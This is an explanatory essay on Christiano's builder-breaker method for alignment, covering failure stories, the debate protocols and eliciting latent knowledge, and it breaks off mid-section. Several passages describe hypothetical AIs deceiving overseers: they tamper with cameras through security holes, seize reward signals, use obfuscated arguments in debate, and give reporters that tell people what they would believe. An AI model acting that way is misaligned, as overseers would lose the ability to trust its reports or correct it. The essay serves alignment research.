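# Paul Christiano's method of seeking impossibility arguments when alignment proposals keep failing

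## The builder–breaker game and what to do when it stalls

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers and users want. Much of the work on it is experimental. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour, and change the training. Paul Christiano has also worked on the problem theoretically. He proposes a training method, looks for a plausible way it could go badly wrong, and tries again with a better method. When every method fails and he can't think of a new one, he asks whether the failures have something in common that would defeat any method. He counts a good argument that they do as a form of success.

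Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory, the mathematics of what machines can learn from data, in 2017. He then did alignment research at the AI company OpenAI and came to run its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In April 2021, he wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) that he was now working full-time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new non-profit for research on "intent alignment", roughly the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. In early 2022, ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu (Alignment Research Center, *ARC is hiring!*). They wanted alignment strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the resulting models worked internally.

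The main account of the method is Christiano's 2021 post *My research methodology*, which describes how he himself works. At each step he looks for a story, which can fall well short of a formal proof. In December of that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the two roles when it presented ARC's procedure as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a plausible case where it fails.

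### What the builder has to find

Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives him and resists his attempts to correct it. He picks this failure because it is so far from what anyone wants. In the comments under the post, he compares it to unzipping a malicious file and finding that the computer now sends a log of every keystroke to a stranger. He feels that careful programmers should be able to rule that out whatever the facts about file compression, and he feels the same way about egregious misalignment. Few failures are different enough from the intended behaviour for that hope to make sense.

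Most known techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on unsettled questions, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wants a method that works in the worst case, meaning the most difficult situation consistent with what is known, however unlikely. This standard is harder to meet, and he grants that meeting it may be impossible, but it makes the research quicker in some ways. Thinking of one story in which a method fails is often easier than working out how the method behaves in practice, and a method that has to work everywhere has to work in toy examples too. He estimated a 25–50% chance of ending up with a method that looks as if it works, in the sense that nobody can tell a plausible story in which it fails.

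The builder's proposal also has to be competitive. Christiano starts from an "unaligned benchmark", a simple way of training a capable AI with no special provision for safety, and asks that the safe version cost little more and perform little worse. Without that condition, the builder could win by proposing that nobody use powerful AI. The post sets no threshold, but Christiano notes that a safe method costing 1.01 times as much as the benchmark is very different from one costing 101 times as much, and that we can only find out which a given proposal is by measuring.

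A failure story is a plausible account of how a proposed method produces an AI that is either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. Most of the difficulty is in judging what counts as plausible. When the researcher Rohin Shah asked how to tell that a story is good enough to justify abandoning a method, Christiano answered that he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible". He starts from an almost empty story (the algorithm didn't work, and then something bad happened) and adds details about what kind of model training produced, why it did well in training, and why it does harm afterwards. He then tries to refute the story, for instance by showing that some other model would have fitted the training data better or been easier to learn. If the details contradict each other, he backtracks. If the story holds up after a fair number of these rounds, he accepts it, since nobody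 could specify every parameter of an imaginary network.

This leaves a lot to judgement. A commenter drafting a summary of the post for the *Alignment Newsletter* liked the approach but doubted they could apply it. They could not see how Christiano's stories differed from a generic one that could be told about any proposal, in which the designers overlook some situation, the model has learned a rule that fails there, and the situation arises. Christiano agreed that drawing the line takes discretion. He requires the story to also explain what about the rule and the situation leads to disaster, but two careful people could still disagree about when a method has failed.

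A failure story also only has to be possible, not likely. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the game, illustrates this with "wireheading", in which an AI trained on rewards seizes control of the reward signal. The breaker claims only that the reward signal cannot rule this out, though readers of alignment research may think that researchers confidently expect it. If a builder proposed a plan that relied on AIs wireheading, the breaker would instead ask what happens if they don't.

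### Three proposals and their failures

The post works through three proposals, each responding to the failure of the one before. The first, the benchmark, is training on human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and acts through motors. Developers train a generative model to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for the plan whose predicted video scores best.

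Suppose the generative model captures the world better than the raters understand it. Then some plans gain influence in ways that are obvious in the model but that no rater would notice. That influence might be enough to take over the cameras and make them show a fictional future. The fiction can look much better than any future that could really happen, so the search picks that plan. Christiano adds details to test the story. The AI changes some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, then sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. One commenter retold the story with dim goblins who build an AI as clever as a person to assemble furniture, and score it by the furniture they see on video. The AI turns its cameras off, drags in finished pieces from the office next door, and scores very well. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually,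 though far from certain. He could find no contradiction between the story and anything he knew, which was enough to rule out human feedback in the game.

An obvious repair is to give the raters AI assistants trained to point out consequences a person would miss, as in iterated amplification and related methods such as AI safety via debate. The story against these methods begins with an AI that learns a model of the world from a large amount of video by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network step by step to fit its data. The model makes valuable predictions about things no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer out of view, and these predictions have no close substitute. But finding the model took far more computation than the trained AI can do when it answers a question, and the intermediate results are too numerous to store in its weights. Nobody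 can split that search into pieces small enough for an assistant, so the assistants never work out the off-screen facts. Developers who leave the world model unused because they distrust it fall behind those who use it, and those who use it still face the problem of hacked cameras.

Both halves of the definition of a failure story matter here, because each way of avoiding one failure leads to the other. The verdict also took longer to reach than this account suggests. Shah recalled that people, probably including Christiano, had raised much the same worry years earlier, with the example of translating between two languages using helpers who each know only one. Christiano replied that until mid-2017 he had thought something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes, because he had pictured the learning itself happening among the assistants. Even in 2021 he did not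 think it "super obvious" that this could not work.

The third proposal, imitative generalization, changes what the training searches for. Instead of letting gradient descent find a model no human can read, developers search among models that a person can understand, perhaps with AI help. They look for one that seems believable to that person and also lets the person predict the data. Write *z* for such a model and *D* for the data. In its simplest form the search looks for the *z* that maximises

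log P(*z*) + log P(*D* | *z*),

where the first term is how believable the person finds *z* and the second is how well the person predicts *D* with its help. The hope is that someone who understands *z* can also work out whether the cameras are lying.

Christiano calls his story against it "exotic." Suppose the best model describes the world at the level of atoms, and the recorded data is easy to read off the simulated atoms. Call these low-level facts *L*. The person also needs a set of facts, *B*, that connects atoms to things people care about, such as whether a camera has been hacked. Adding *B* cannot make the whole more probable, because P(*L*, *B*) is at most P(*L*) and normally smaller. It does not improve the predictions either, because *L* already yields the data. So the search selects *L* alone, which predicts every pixel but leaves the person unable to answer the questions that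 matter.

Then he checked the story and found it inconsistent. The computer that runs the simulation is part of the world it simulates, and no computer can run a detailed low-level simulation of a situation that includes itself. The story therefore no longer counted against imitative generalization, but it was easy to repair. An AI that has to treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way could still use concepts that are lower-level than the ones people are used to, or simply alien, and the gap between *L* and *B* returns. Christiano judged that the repaired story could probably happen and went back to looking for a better method, though he allowed that more scrutiny might reveal further inconsistencies.

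One commenter doubted that this third story ends in egregious misalignment, since the humans would surely notice that the model gave them no information about the things they cared about and would send the AI back to search again. One possible answer, based on the post's own rule, is that if every more readable model predicts less well, sending the AI back sacrifices performance, and the method fails on competitiveness. However, that answer requires a steep trade-off, which the story does not establish.

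### The order of the moves

Christiano keeps a stock of methods and failure stories in mind, and his next step depends on which of them are still standing.

1. If he has no failure story yet for some class of methods, he tries to tell one against the whole class. The story about off-screen facts was of this kind, since it counted against debate as much as against amplification. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats the game as a cooperative one and gives the breaker similar advice: a good counterexample rules out as many similar proposals as possible.
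2. If the class survives, he fills in the details of the method, because a specific method is easier to attack than a vague one. Should a fully precise method still survive, it is time to implement it and see how it does in practice.
3. More often, every current method looks doomed. He then tries to design a new one, using the old failure stories as a list of difficulties it has to handle. Imitative generalization came about in this way.
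4. If no new method comes to mind, he goes back to the stories and presses on their details. Some may turn out to be inconsistent. Others may conflict with something he is willing to assume about the world, in which case he states the assumption and discards them. His example is the "strategy-stealing assumption", roughly that for any plan an AI could use to gain influence, people with AI help have a plan that serves their own ends about as well.
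5. If the stories hold up and there is still no new method, he tries to unify and generalise them into an account of why alignment might be impossible. He calls this a second kind of "victory condition", for reasons that the next section takes up.

The fourth move is the most open to abuse, because a builder who can add assumptions freely can assume the problem away. A commenter who thought alignment researchers were too reluctant to add assumptions asked whether it would count to assume that a certain disastrous misprediction, though possible in theory, is very unlikely. The commenter suggested that experiments could make this assumption more credible. It would not count under the rule in the report on eliciting latent knowledge, where Christiano and colleagues require a method to work in every test case that is logically consistent and physically possible, however improbable. *Builder/Breaker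 for Deconfusion* is more lenient and lets the builder argue that a conclusion is merely probable, as long as the assumptions about probability are explicit.

### Success, impossibility and being stuck

A few symbols make the differences between the possible endings easier to see. Let *m* be a training method and *w* a plausible world, meaning one consistent with everything known and assumed. Let S(*m*, *w*) mean that using method *m* in world *w* gives an AI that is both competitive and not egregiously misaligned, which is what "safe" means in the table. Let *T* be the set of methods tried so far. ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and ¬ means "not".

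| Claim | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | ∃*m* ∀*w* S(*m*, *w*) | Some method is safe in every plausible world |
| Impossibility | ∀*m* ∃*w* ¬S(*m*, *w*) | Every method fails in some plausible world |
| Hard case, at full strength | ∃*w* ∀*m* ¬S(*m*, *w*) | One plausible world defeats every method |
| Stalled search | ∀*m* ∈ *T* ∃*w* ¬S(*m*, *w*) | Each method tried so far fails in some plausible world |

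Impossibility is the exact negation of success, meaning that every method fails in some world. A hard case at full strength, a single world that defeats every method, implies impossibility, but not the reverse. Suppose there are only two methods and two worlds, and the first method fails only in the first world and the second only in the second. Every method fails somewhere, but neither world defeats both. The builder's obvious reply is a third method that finds out which world it is in and then uses whichever of the first two works there. If such a method exists, the problem only seemed impossible because the list of methods was too short. So for the fifth move, Christiano has to find a failure for each method and also explain why no combination of the methods works in every world.

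The hard cases he expects to find are weaker than the one in the table. He describes them in the post as simple situations in which egregious misalignment "feels inevitable". In practice, this means that every known method fails, so *m* ranges only over *T*. Such a case doesn't rule out methods nobody has thought of, but it is more useful than a stalled search with a different explanation for each failure, because it gives the next builder one small problem to work on.

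Christiano's test for success has a similar gap. He would accept a method if nobody could think of a failure story for it, even though one might exist. When a commenter pointed this out, Christiano replied that the distinction hardly matters until somebody has such a method. At that point the game "kind of flips around", and the task becomes explaining why no failure story is possible.

Another commenter pointed out that the whole procedure resembles counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a programming technique in which a computer searches for a program that is correct on every input. Forge's *CEGIS and Synthesis*, a textbook chapter, introduces it with the problem of finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. To show that a given algorithm fails, a solver needs to find only one network on which it goes wrong.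 Finding an algorithm that is right on all networks is much harder, because it combines a "there is" with a "for every". The technique gets around this by alternating between guessing a program and looking for an input that breaks it. If there is none, it stops. Otherwise it adds that input to a list, finds a new program that handles everything on the list, and searches for a breaking input again.

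This is close to Christiano's loop, with methods in place of programs and plausible worlds in place of inputs. The list of inputs corresponds to his stock of failure stories, and finding a program that handles the whole list corresponds to his third move. The low-level physics story also has a counterpart in counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a related technique that the same commenter mentioned. In this technique, the computer checks a simplified model of a program, tests whether each error it finds could occur in the real program, and corrects the model if it couldn't.

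The comparison fails when the search stalls. Suppose a solver searches a well-defined set of candidate programs and establishes that each one fails on at least one input from a finite list. This proves that no program in the set is correct on all inputs. If the list contains only one input, that input is a hard case in the strongest sense, because every program in the set fails on it. A researcher who cannot think of a method to handle all the failure stories has established much less, because nobody has written down or searched the set of possible methods. To show that no method works, the researcher would need an argument that also covers the untried ones, and the loop itself does not produce one.

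## Why look for impossibility, and the objections

Christiano expects a stalled search to lead to an explanation fairly often, mainly because of how theoretical problems have gone in the past. In *My research methodology*, he writes that across almost all of mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or work out clearly why they can't. He thinks the worst-case version of alignment is more like a theory problem than alignment in practice, which is messy. He sees a similar pattern in engineering, where people given enough time learn either how to improve an engine or what limits prevent them from doing so.

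An obvious counterexample is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. When Christiano wrote, decades of work had failed to settle it. He accepts that worst-case alignment could be just as hard, though he thinks such cases are rare. Although researchers haven't settled P versus NP, he says they have found results about why it is so hard to settle. He would consider a similar result about alignment very good.

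An impossibility argument would also be useful in practice, because some of its premises are claims about the world that experiments might refute. Ofer gave an example in the comments on the post. Many alignment schemes use helper models to train or check a more powerful one. Suppose no model is both capable enough to help and simple enough that researchers can rule out egregious misalignment, or at least catch it in time. Then every such scheme must at some point train a dangerous helper with nothing to check it. Ofer compared this to evolution, which went from the first mammal (safe but not useful) to humans (useful but not safe) without obviously producing anything that was both. The comparison is weak evidence, since evolution was not selecting for such a creature. But the argument applies to a whole class of schemes, and it shows that their designers have to establish that a suitable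 helper exists.

This second kind of success matters more if the first is unlikely, and Christiano gives 25–50% odds of finding a method with no known failure story. He bases this estimate on what he calls a "soup of optimistic intuitions". One is that the problem looked much harder to him ten years earlier. Another is that modern machine learning runs largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper, so alignment might too. He also thinks that if alignment were impossible, someone could probably say why, and he has not yet seen a good reason.

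The argument from silence is valid, but its strength depends on how hard people have looked. Suppose we start at even odds that alignment is possible, and that if it were impossible, there would be a 40% chance that somebody had explained why by now. Hearing no explanation then raises the probability that alignment is possible to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63%. If the chance of an explanation by now were only 10%, the probability would rise to just 53%. Christiano says that very few people were working in this way in 2021, which suggests the smaller increase.

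### How computer scientists prove that something is impossible

Another commenter compared Christiano's procedure to the computer scientist Nancy Lynch's advice on impossibility proofs. Her *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (1989) surveys more than a hundred results about what groups of communicating computers cannot do, or cannot do efficiently. She recommends first trying to derive the result from something already proved impossible. If that fails, intuition can suggest whether the task is possible, but hers had been wrong about half the time. She and her colleagues would then often alternate between looking for an algorithm and, when they got stuck, looking for a proof that none exists. She advises against working only on the proof, because the task may turn out to be possible.

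This happened in one of her own projects. Several processes share a resource that only one may use at a time, and they coordinate through a single shared variable. Lynch and her colleagues wanted to know how many values the variable needs to ensure that no process is locked out forever. They had a lower bound of *n*/2 values for *n* processes, given a technical assumption, and were trying to raise it to *n*. It seemed very unlikely that the processes could share fairly if the variable had too few values to register them all. But each idea for a proof failed, and the reasons for the failures suggested what an algorithm would have to look like. They built one with those features, and it needed only about *n*/2 values.

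These experts had found no method and had a convincing intuition that none existed, but they were wrong. They lacked an argument that covers algorithms nobody has written. Lynch explains that such proofs in her field all rest on the fact that a process must do the same thing in any two situations that look the same to it. For example, with two processes and a variable that has only two values, a case analysis finds two situations that look identical to the first process, although the second process is using the resource in one and is idle in the other. If the first process goes ahead, it breaks the rules in one situation, and if it waits forever, it breaks them in the other. This is true however the algorithm works, so a cleverer algorithm doesn't help.

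Lynch says that impossibility proofs are easier in distributed computing than in most areas because limited local knowledge is such a powerful constraint, and Christiano may not find one as convenient in alignment. She also insists that "it is not possible to fake an impossibility proof", since the problem and the permitted solutions both need exact definitions. If the requirements are too strong, the task may be impossible for trivial reasons, and if they are too weak, a trivial algorithm may meet them. Christiano concedes that his problem is "incredibly imprecise" and calls this a big reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems. He replies that early cryptographers also began with stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security.

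A good impossibility theorem can also show what to change. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008) describes a 1985 proof that no algorithm can guarantee that computers will agree on a common value if one machine may fail and messages may take arbitrarily long. The proof ended a dispute that had run for five to ten years. Researchers already knew how to reach agreement when the machines run in step, so the theorem showed that timing was the assumption that mattered. People still built systems for reaching agreement, and Lynch notes that impossibility results often lead researchers to randomised algorithms, including one for this problem.

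### A test case from AI debate

Christiano had already encountered a suspected limit of this sort in 2020. In AI safety via debate, two AIs argue about the answer to a question and a human judges. The debaters break each claim into smaller ones and pursue a disputed one until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide. In theory, this could let a judge settle questions whose full arguments are far too long to read, but the theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

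In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe testing debate with human debaters and judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block them. For instance, to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording, they let each debater question a copy of the other to pin down what a statement meant. However, a dishonest debater could still often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

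Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number chosen to be very hard to factor. The honest debater says that it has prime factors, and cites a test that can prove this without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and says that there are no prime factors below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without starting to factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can then divide each range again, and almost every range the judge checks will contain no factors. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof has a mistake somewhere. Since checking a few steps finds nothing wrong with either argument, the judge cannot tell them apart.

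Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different that a judge could learn to distrust the dishonest kind. They worried more about the physics questions they had been using, because they thought a dishonest debater could use a general recipe for all of them. The debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim supports their answer, then defend the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

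They had no fix, and suggested that the problem might be an important quantitative limit on both debate and iterated amplification. They also said that a judge who checks steps at random can still trust an argument if it is short, or if it is robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors.

Five years later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced a debate protocol designed around robust arguments. One debater, the prover, divides the main claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and a human judges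 the last round.

This means the estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If one of *q* sub-claims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 1/*q* chance of being false. The prover cannot identify a probability that is badly wrong, so it gains almost nothing from the deception. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, averaged over questions, an estimator can do this against any prover of comparable computing power. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with *q*, so each step can use only a few sub-claims.

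The assumption that makes the protocol useful is stability. Let ε be the largest chance that any single sub-claim's answer is wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if, however the errors are correlated,

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we accept the majority result. About a quarter of the favourable studies have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. But if an argument has *q* steps that must all be true, one error is enough, so ρ is *q*. With 1,000 steps, a 0.1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certain to be wrong, if exactly one step always fails.

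If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it still doesn't reward lying. The designers therefore say that stability is needed for usefulness, not safety. In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but that it doesn't solve the original examples. The 2020 problem was to tell long honest arguments from dishonest ones, and it was always possible to stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. For example, the protocol leaves out mathematical proofs, in which every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence for a claim, but they leave open how often this happens in practice.

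Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, later gave a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for each question instead of an average. They also proved that no protocol in this framework can do much better. If even the best way of breaking down a question has sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^*d* human judgements or more. For three levels of 99 sub-claims with ρ = 4, that is about 64 judgements, compared with 970,299 to check everything. To be right 90% of the time, a checker needs at least 0.8 × 64, or 52 when rounded up.

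The proof resembles the ones Lynch surveyed. For any checker that asks too few questions, there is a set of human judgements that would reverse the conclusion if they changed, and that the checker will probably never query. If it doesn't query them, it cannot detect the change. This is a real "no method exists" result, since it applies even to protocols nobody has thought of. The proof assumes that human judgement is a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing that assumption, though they doubt anyone could "read the code" of a human judge.

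The episode supports Christiano's hopes fairly well. The failure story from 2020 described the property that made later progress possible, and researchers eventually turned the suspected limit into a theorem. But the theorem took six years and covers only one family of debate protocols, a small part of the alignment problem. Even a full solution to obfuscated arguments would be only one part of the safety case in UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which also requires good human input and guarantees that training explores enough. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, 2026), discussed in the next section, comes closer to Christiano's main problem with a theorem about honesty.

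### Objections and replies

The *Alignment Newsletter* commenter who doubted that they could apply the method argued that designers can never consider every circumstance, so whatever constraints they put on an AI's thinking might misfire in one they missed. Only a proof that assumes nothing about the AI's circumstances would protect against this, and the commenter thought such a proof nearly impossible to get. If this counted as a failure story, it would rule out every method, and Christiano could declare alignment impossible without learning anything. He excludes it by requiring a story to explain how the disaster comes about. The commenter accepted this and said the difficulty was that they couldn't reproduce his intuitions. Relying on those intuitions seems reasonable for one person's research, but an impossibility argument has to persuade people who don't share them.

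The researcher Wei Dai asked why the analogy with cryptography didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. Cryptographers have precise definitions and proofs, yet attackers still break systems that were supposedly proved secure. Dai also asked what Christiano would do if he couldn't become confident in the definitions, assumptions and proofs behind an alignment method. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks that a security proof doesn't rule out, and that these go unfixed mostly because people don't care enough about security. He guessed that this was true of SSH, a standard protocol for logging in to remote computers. He also thought the analogy was imperfect, since alignment is more about not creating an adversary in the first place. But he said he might become more pessimistic if he saw concrete cases of analyses that were wrong in subtle and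 surprising ways.

According to a footnote in the July 2026 version of the prover–estimator debate paper, the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each sub-claim. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the mistake. This favours Dai a little, because specialists had published a formal guarantee about AI oversight that did not hold. But because the theorem was stated precisely, other people could check and repair it, which is harder to do with a story.

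Other critics challenged the intuition behind Christiano's optimism, that egregious misalignment is an extreme and somewhat strange failure. One commenter found this bizarre, arguing that such misalignment is the default result of optimising for almost anything and that nobody knows how to write code that avoids it. Another answered that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet real bridges almost always stay up. The reply was that this depends on someone being able to design a bridge that stands. Christiano reworded the post, but he did not accept that optimising for almost anything has the same result as trying to build something useful. He said that much of the disagreement came from his greater confidence that improvised measures would work for long enough. Still, he agreed that losing the intuition would change his conclusion, just as he would wonder why engineers should be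 able to build a bridge that survives even the worst case. If the critics are right, he overestimates the odds of finding a method, and the search for impossibility matters more.

Another worry is that toy cases mislead. Christiano's stories feature AIs that simulate atoms or deduce consequences from axioms, and real neural networks are much messier. He replies that a method that fails on simple thinking is unlikely to work on complicated thinking, and that he knows of no alignment scheme that relies on complexity to succeed. One commenter was more concerned about methods that work on toy cases but fail in practice. Christiano finds this more plausible, but says he would move on to harder cases once he had solved the simple ones. His reply works better for methods than for impossibility arguments, because a toy case can show that a method isn't safe in every possible world without showing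 that the actual world resembles the toy.

A related question is whether theory gets enough feedback from reality. Christiano put the chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, and that only empirical work would matter, at perhaps 50%, and he wanted both kinds of work to proceed in parallel. The debate research gives a good reason to do both, since a breaker with a long list of failure stories can't tell from the list alone which deserve attention first. Irving and others had raised the general problem behind obfuscated arguments years before 2020. Christiano later said that it should have been clear from the start, but that so many parts of the approach might have failed that not all of them got enough scrutiny. The experiments showed that people could often produce such arguments in ordinary language, without any obvious sign of dishonesty.

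Some people reject the worst-case standard itself. A reviewer of ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge found it strange to drop a proposal because of a single counterexample, and would have ranked proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster. The reviewer also asked what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI within two years and had no solution. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. One reason, which a commenter on the essay emphasised, is that the worst case is often far easier to reason about than a realistic one. That is a good reason to start there, but it isn't evidence of how likely the worst case is.

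The difference matters most once somebody has an impossibility result. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that computational limits rule out a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use, but says particular restricted systems may still be easy to verify. Barnes similarly thinks obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice, either because they are hard to construct for an arbitrary claim or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. Barnes can easily think of exceptions, but allows that they may be rare, and would like to see experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question.

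## A worked case: eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's December 2021 report applies the game to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including facts people cannot check. The problem grew out of the hacked-camera example in Christiano's earlier post. If an AI can predict what a camera will show after being tampered with, its calculations must represent the tampering somewhere. People could avoid the disaster if they could get the AI to report the tampering.

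### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. The owner can watch through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI chooses its actions as in Christiano's human-feedback benchmark. A predictor forecasts the video that each plan would lead to, and the AI carries out the plan whose video people would rate highest. Some plans keep thieves out, but others swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good.

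More cameras might help for a while, but the owner would then be in a race against the vault's own AI. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano later argued against several such plans, including having an AI design extra sensors or experiments to expose tampering. ARC instead wanted to be able to ask what had happened, so it adds a reporter, a component that answers questions and can read the predictor's internal calculations. The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer with confidence, such as those about a vault run by a weak AI that tampers only clumsily. The hope is that it will still answer honestly when people can no longer tell what happened.

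The breaker's counterexample (ARC's word for a failure story) assumes that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which others. Real neural networks are messier, but one could work this way, and the method has to handle that case. Under this assumption, two very different reporters would do well in training.

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, and people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag", the direct translator finds the diamond's position and picks the matching description. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person watching would conclude, and answers with that.

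An example with invented numbers shows the difference. The reporter trains on 1,000 cases in which people can judge whether the diamond is still in the vault. It then answers the same question about 100 plans from a stronger AI.

| Stage | What happens | Cases | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Diamond stays put | 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Theft in plain view | 60 | No | No | No |
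| Training | Theft with obvious tampering | 40 | No | No | No |
| New plans | Diamond stays put | 70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New plans | Theft in plain view | 20 | No | No | No |
| New plans | Theft with invisible tampering | 10 | No | No | Yes |

Neither reporter makes mistakes in training, so their training loss is equal, and it would still be equal after a million more training cases that people can judge. On the new plans, the direct translator gets all 100 right and the human simulator gets 90. The ten errors matter because the AI is searching for plans that get good answers, and those ten plans get them.

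Mistakes in the labels would break the tie in favor of the human simulator. If tampering had fooled people in 3 of the 1,000 cases, the human simulator would copy all three errors and keep a loss of 0, while the direct translator's error rate would be 0.3%. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside. They thought developers could reduce such errors, for instance by rechecking the few labels that most influence the reporter. They also thought that even perfect data might not produce the direct translator.

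### Better data

The builder's first fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than an observer does. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then answers the questions. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives wrong answers in training, but the direct translator doesn't.

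The breaker responds with a more thorough simulator that checks all hundred flaws before deciding what a person would believe. It fails to detect a trick only when the predictor does too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the two reporters are tied again. They give different answers when the AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting some fact about transistors that no human knows.

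People could learn such facts, so the builder next proposes that AI assistants, trained by debate or iterated amplification, speed up science until the operator understands as much as the predictor. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that this training works. The counterexample resembles Christiano's earlier one against amplification: gradient descent may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than any process resembling science. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes, which might cost much less to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. A method that stays competitive may therefore exhaust its budget before people learn everything the predictor has learned. The breaker's reporter then simulates a person with the best understanding possible within that budget.

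Imitative generalization avoids this by having people adopt whatever model predicts best. As in Christiano's earlier post, the trouble is that the best model may contain nothing a person would recognise as a diamond or a robber. The ELK report adds that people could possibly get around this by studying the model once they have it. It compares this to aliens handing us the code for the simulation we live in. Discovering the code ourselves might take tens of thousands of years, but once we had it running, we might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to everyday things. Even so, the builder has to explain how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model they might receive, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no such explanation. *ARC's first technical report*, a short post announcing the work, describes learning this correspondence as the core difficulty.

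Better data can rule out one simulator, but a better-informed simulator will still fit the new labels. This happens whenever the labels come from human judgement, however well informed, because a reporter that copies the judgement will fit them. Since answers alone can't distinguish this reporter from the direct translator, ARC turned to how the two reporters compute their answers.

### Penalties on the reporter's computation

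The builder can add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = error on the questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The reporters tie on the first term, so training should favour whichever has the smaller penalty. ARC tried five.

The direct translator can be more complex than the human simulator, even though it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. Those definitions can get longer without limit as the predictor grows, but the model of people stays the same size. ARC illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of moving objects. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for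 each type of object, which grows in proportion to the object's size. The human simulator stores a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly, so it is simpler if the objects are large enough.

Favoring reporters that use less computation time might select the direct translator, because the human simulator has to reason through a person's picture of the world to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But looking things up is also slow in a big enough predictor. With 10¹³ variables, almost any answer might depend on a great many of them. ARC thought this counterexample was weaker than the earlier ones, because it works only if the reasoning problems in the training data are fairly easy for the human simulator. ARC could not rule out that cleverly chosen harder problems would make the direct translator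 reliably faster.

**Downstream variables.** Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips on camera. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the theft happens. The human simulator also needs the rest of the video to determine whether anyone will find out. The builder therefore penalizes a reporter for all the computation used to produce the values it reads. The breaker replies with a very competent robber who fixes the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is fixed, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but still uncertain whether it will be. A bad reporter can stop as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It therefore finishes before the direct translator and reports that the diamond is safe.

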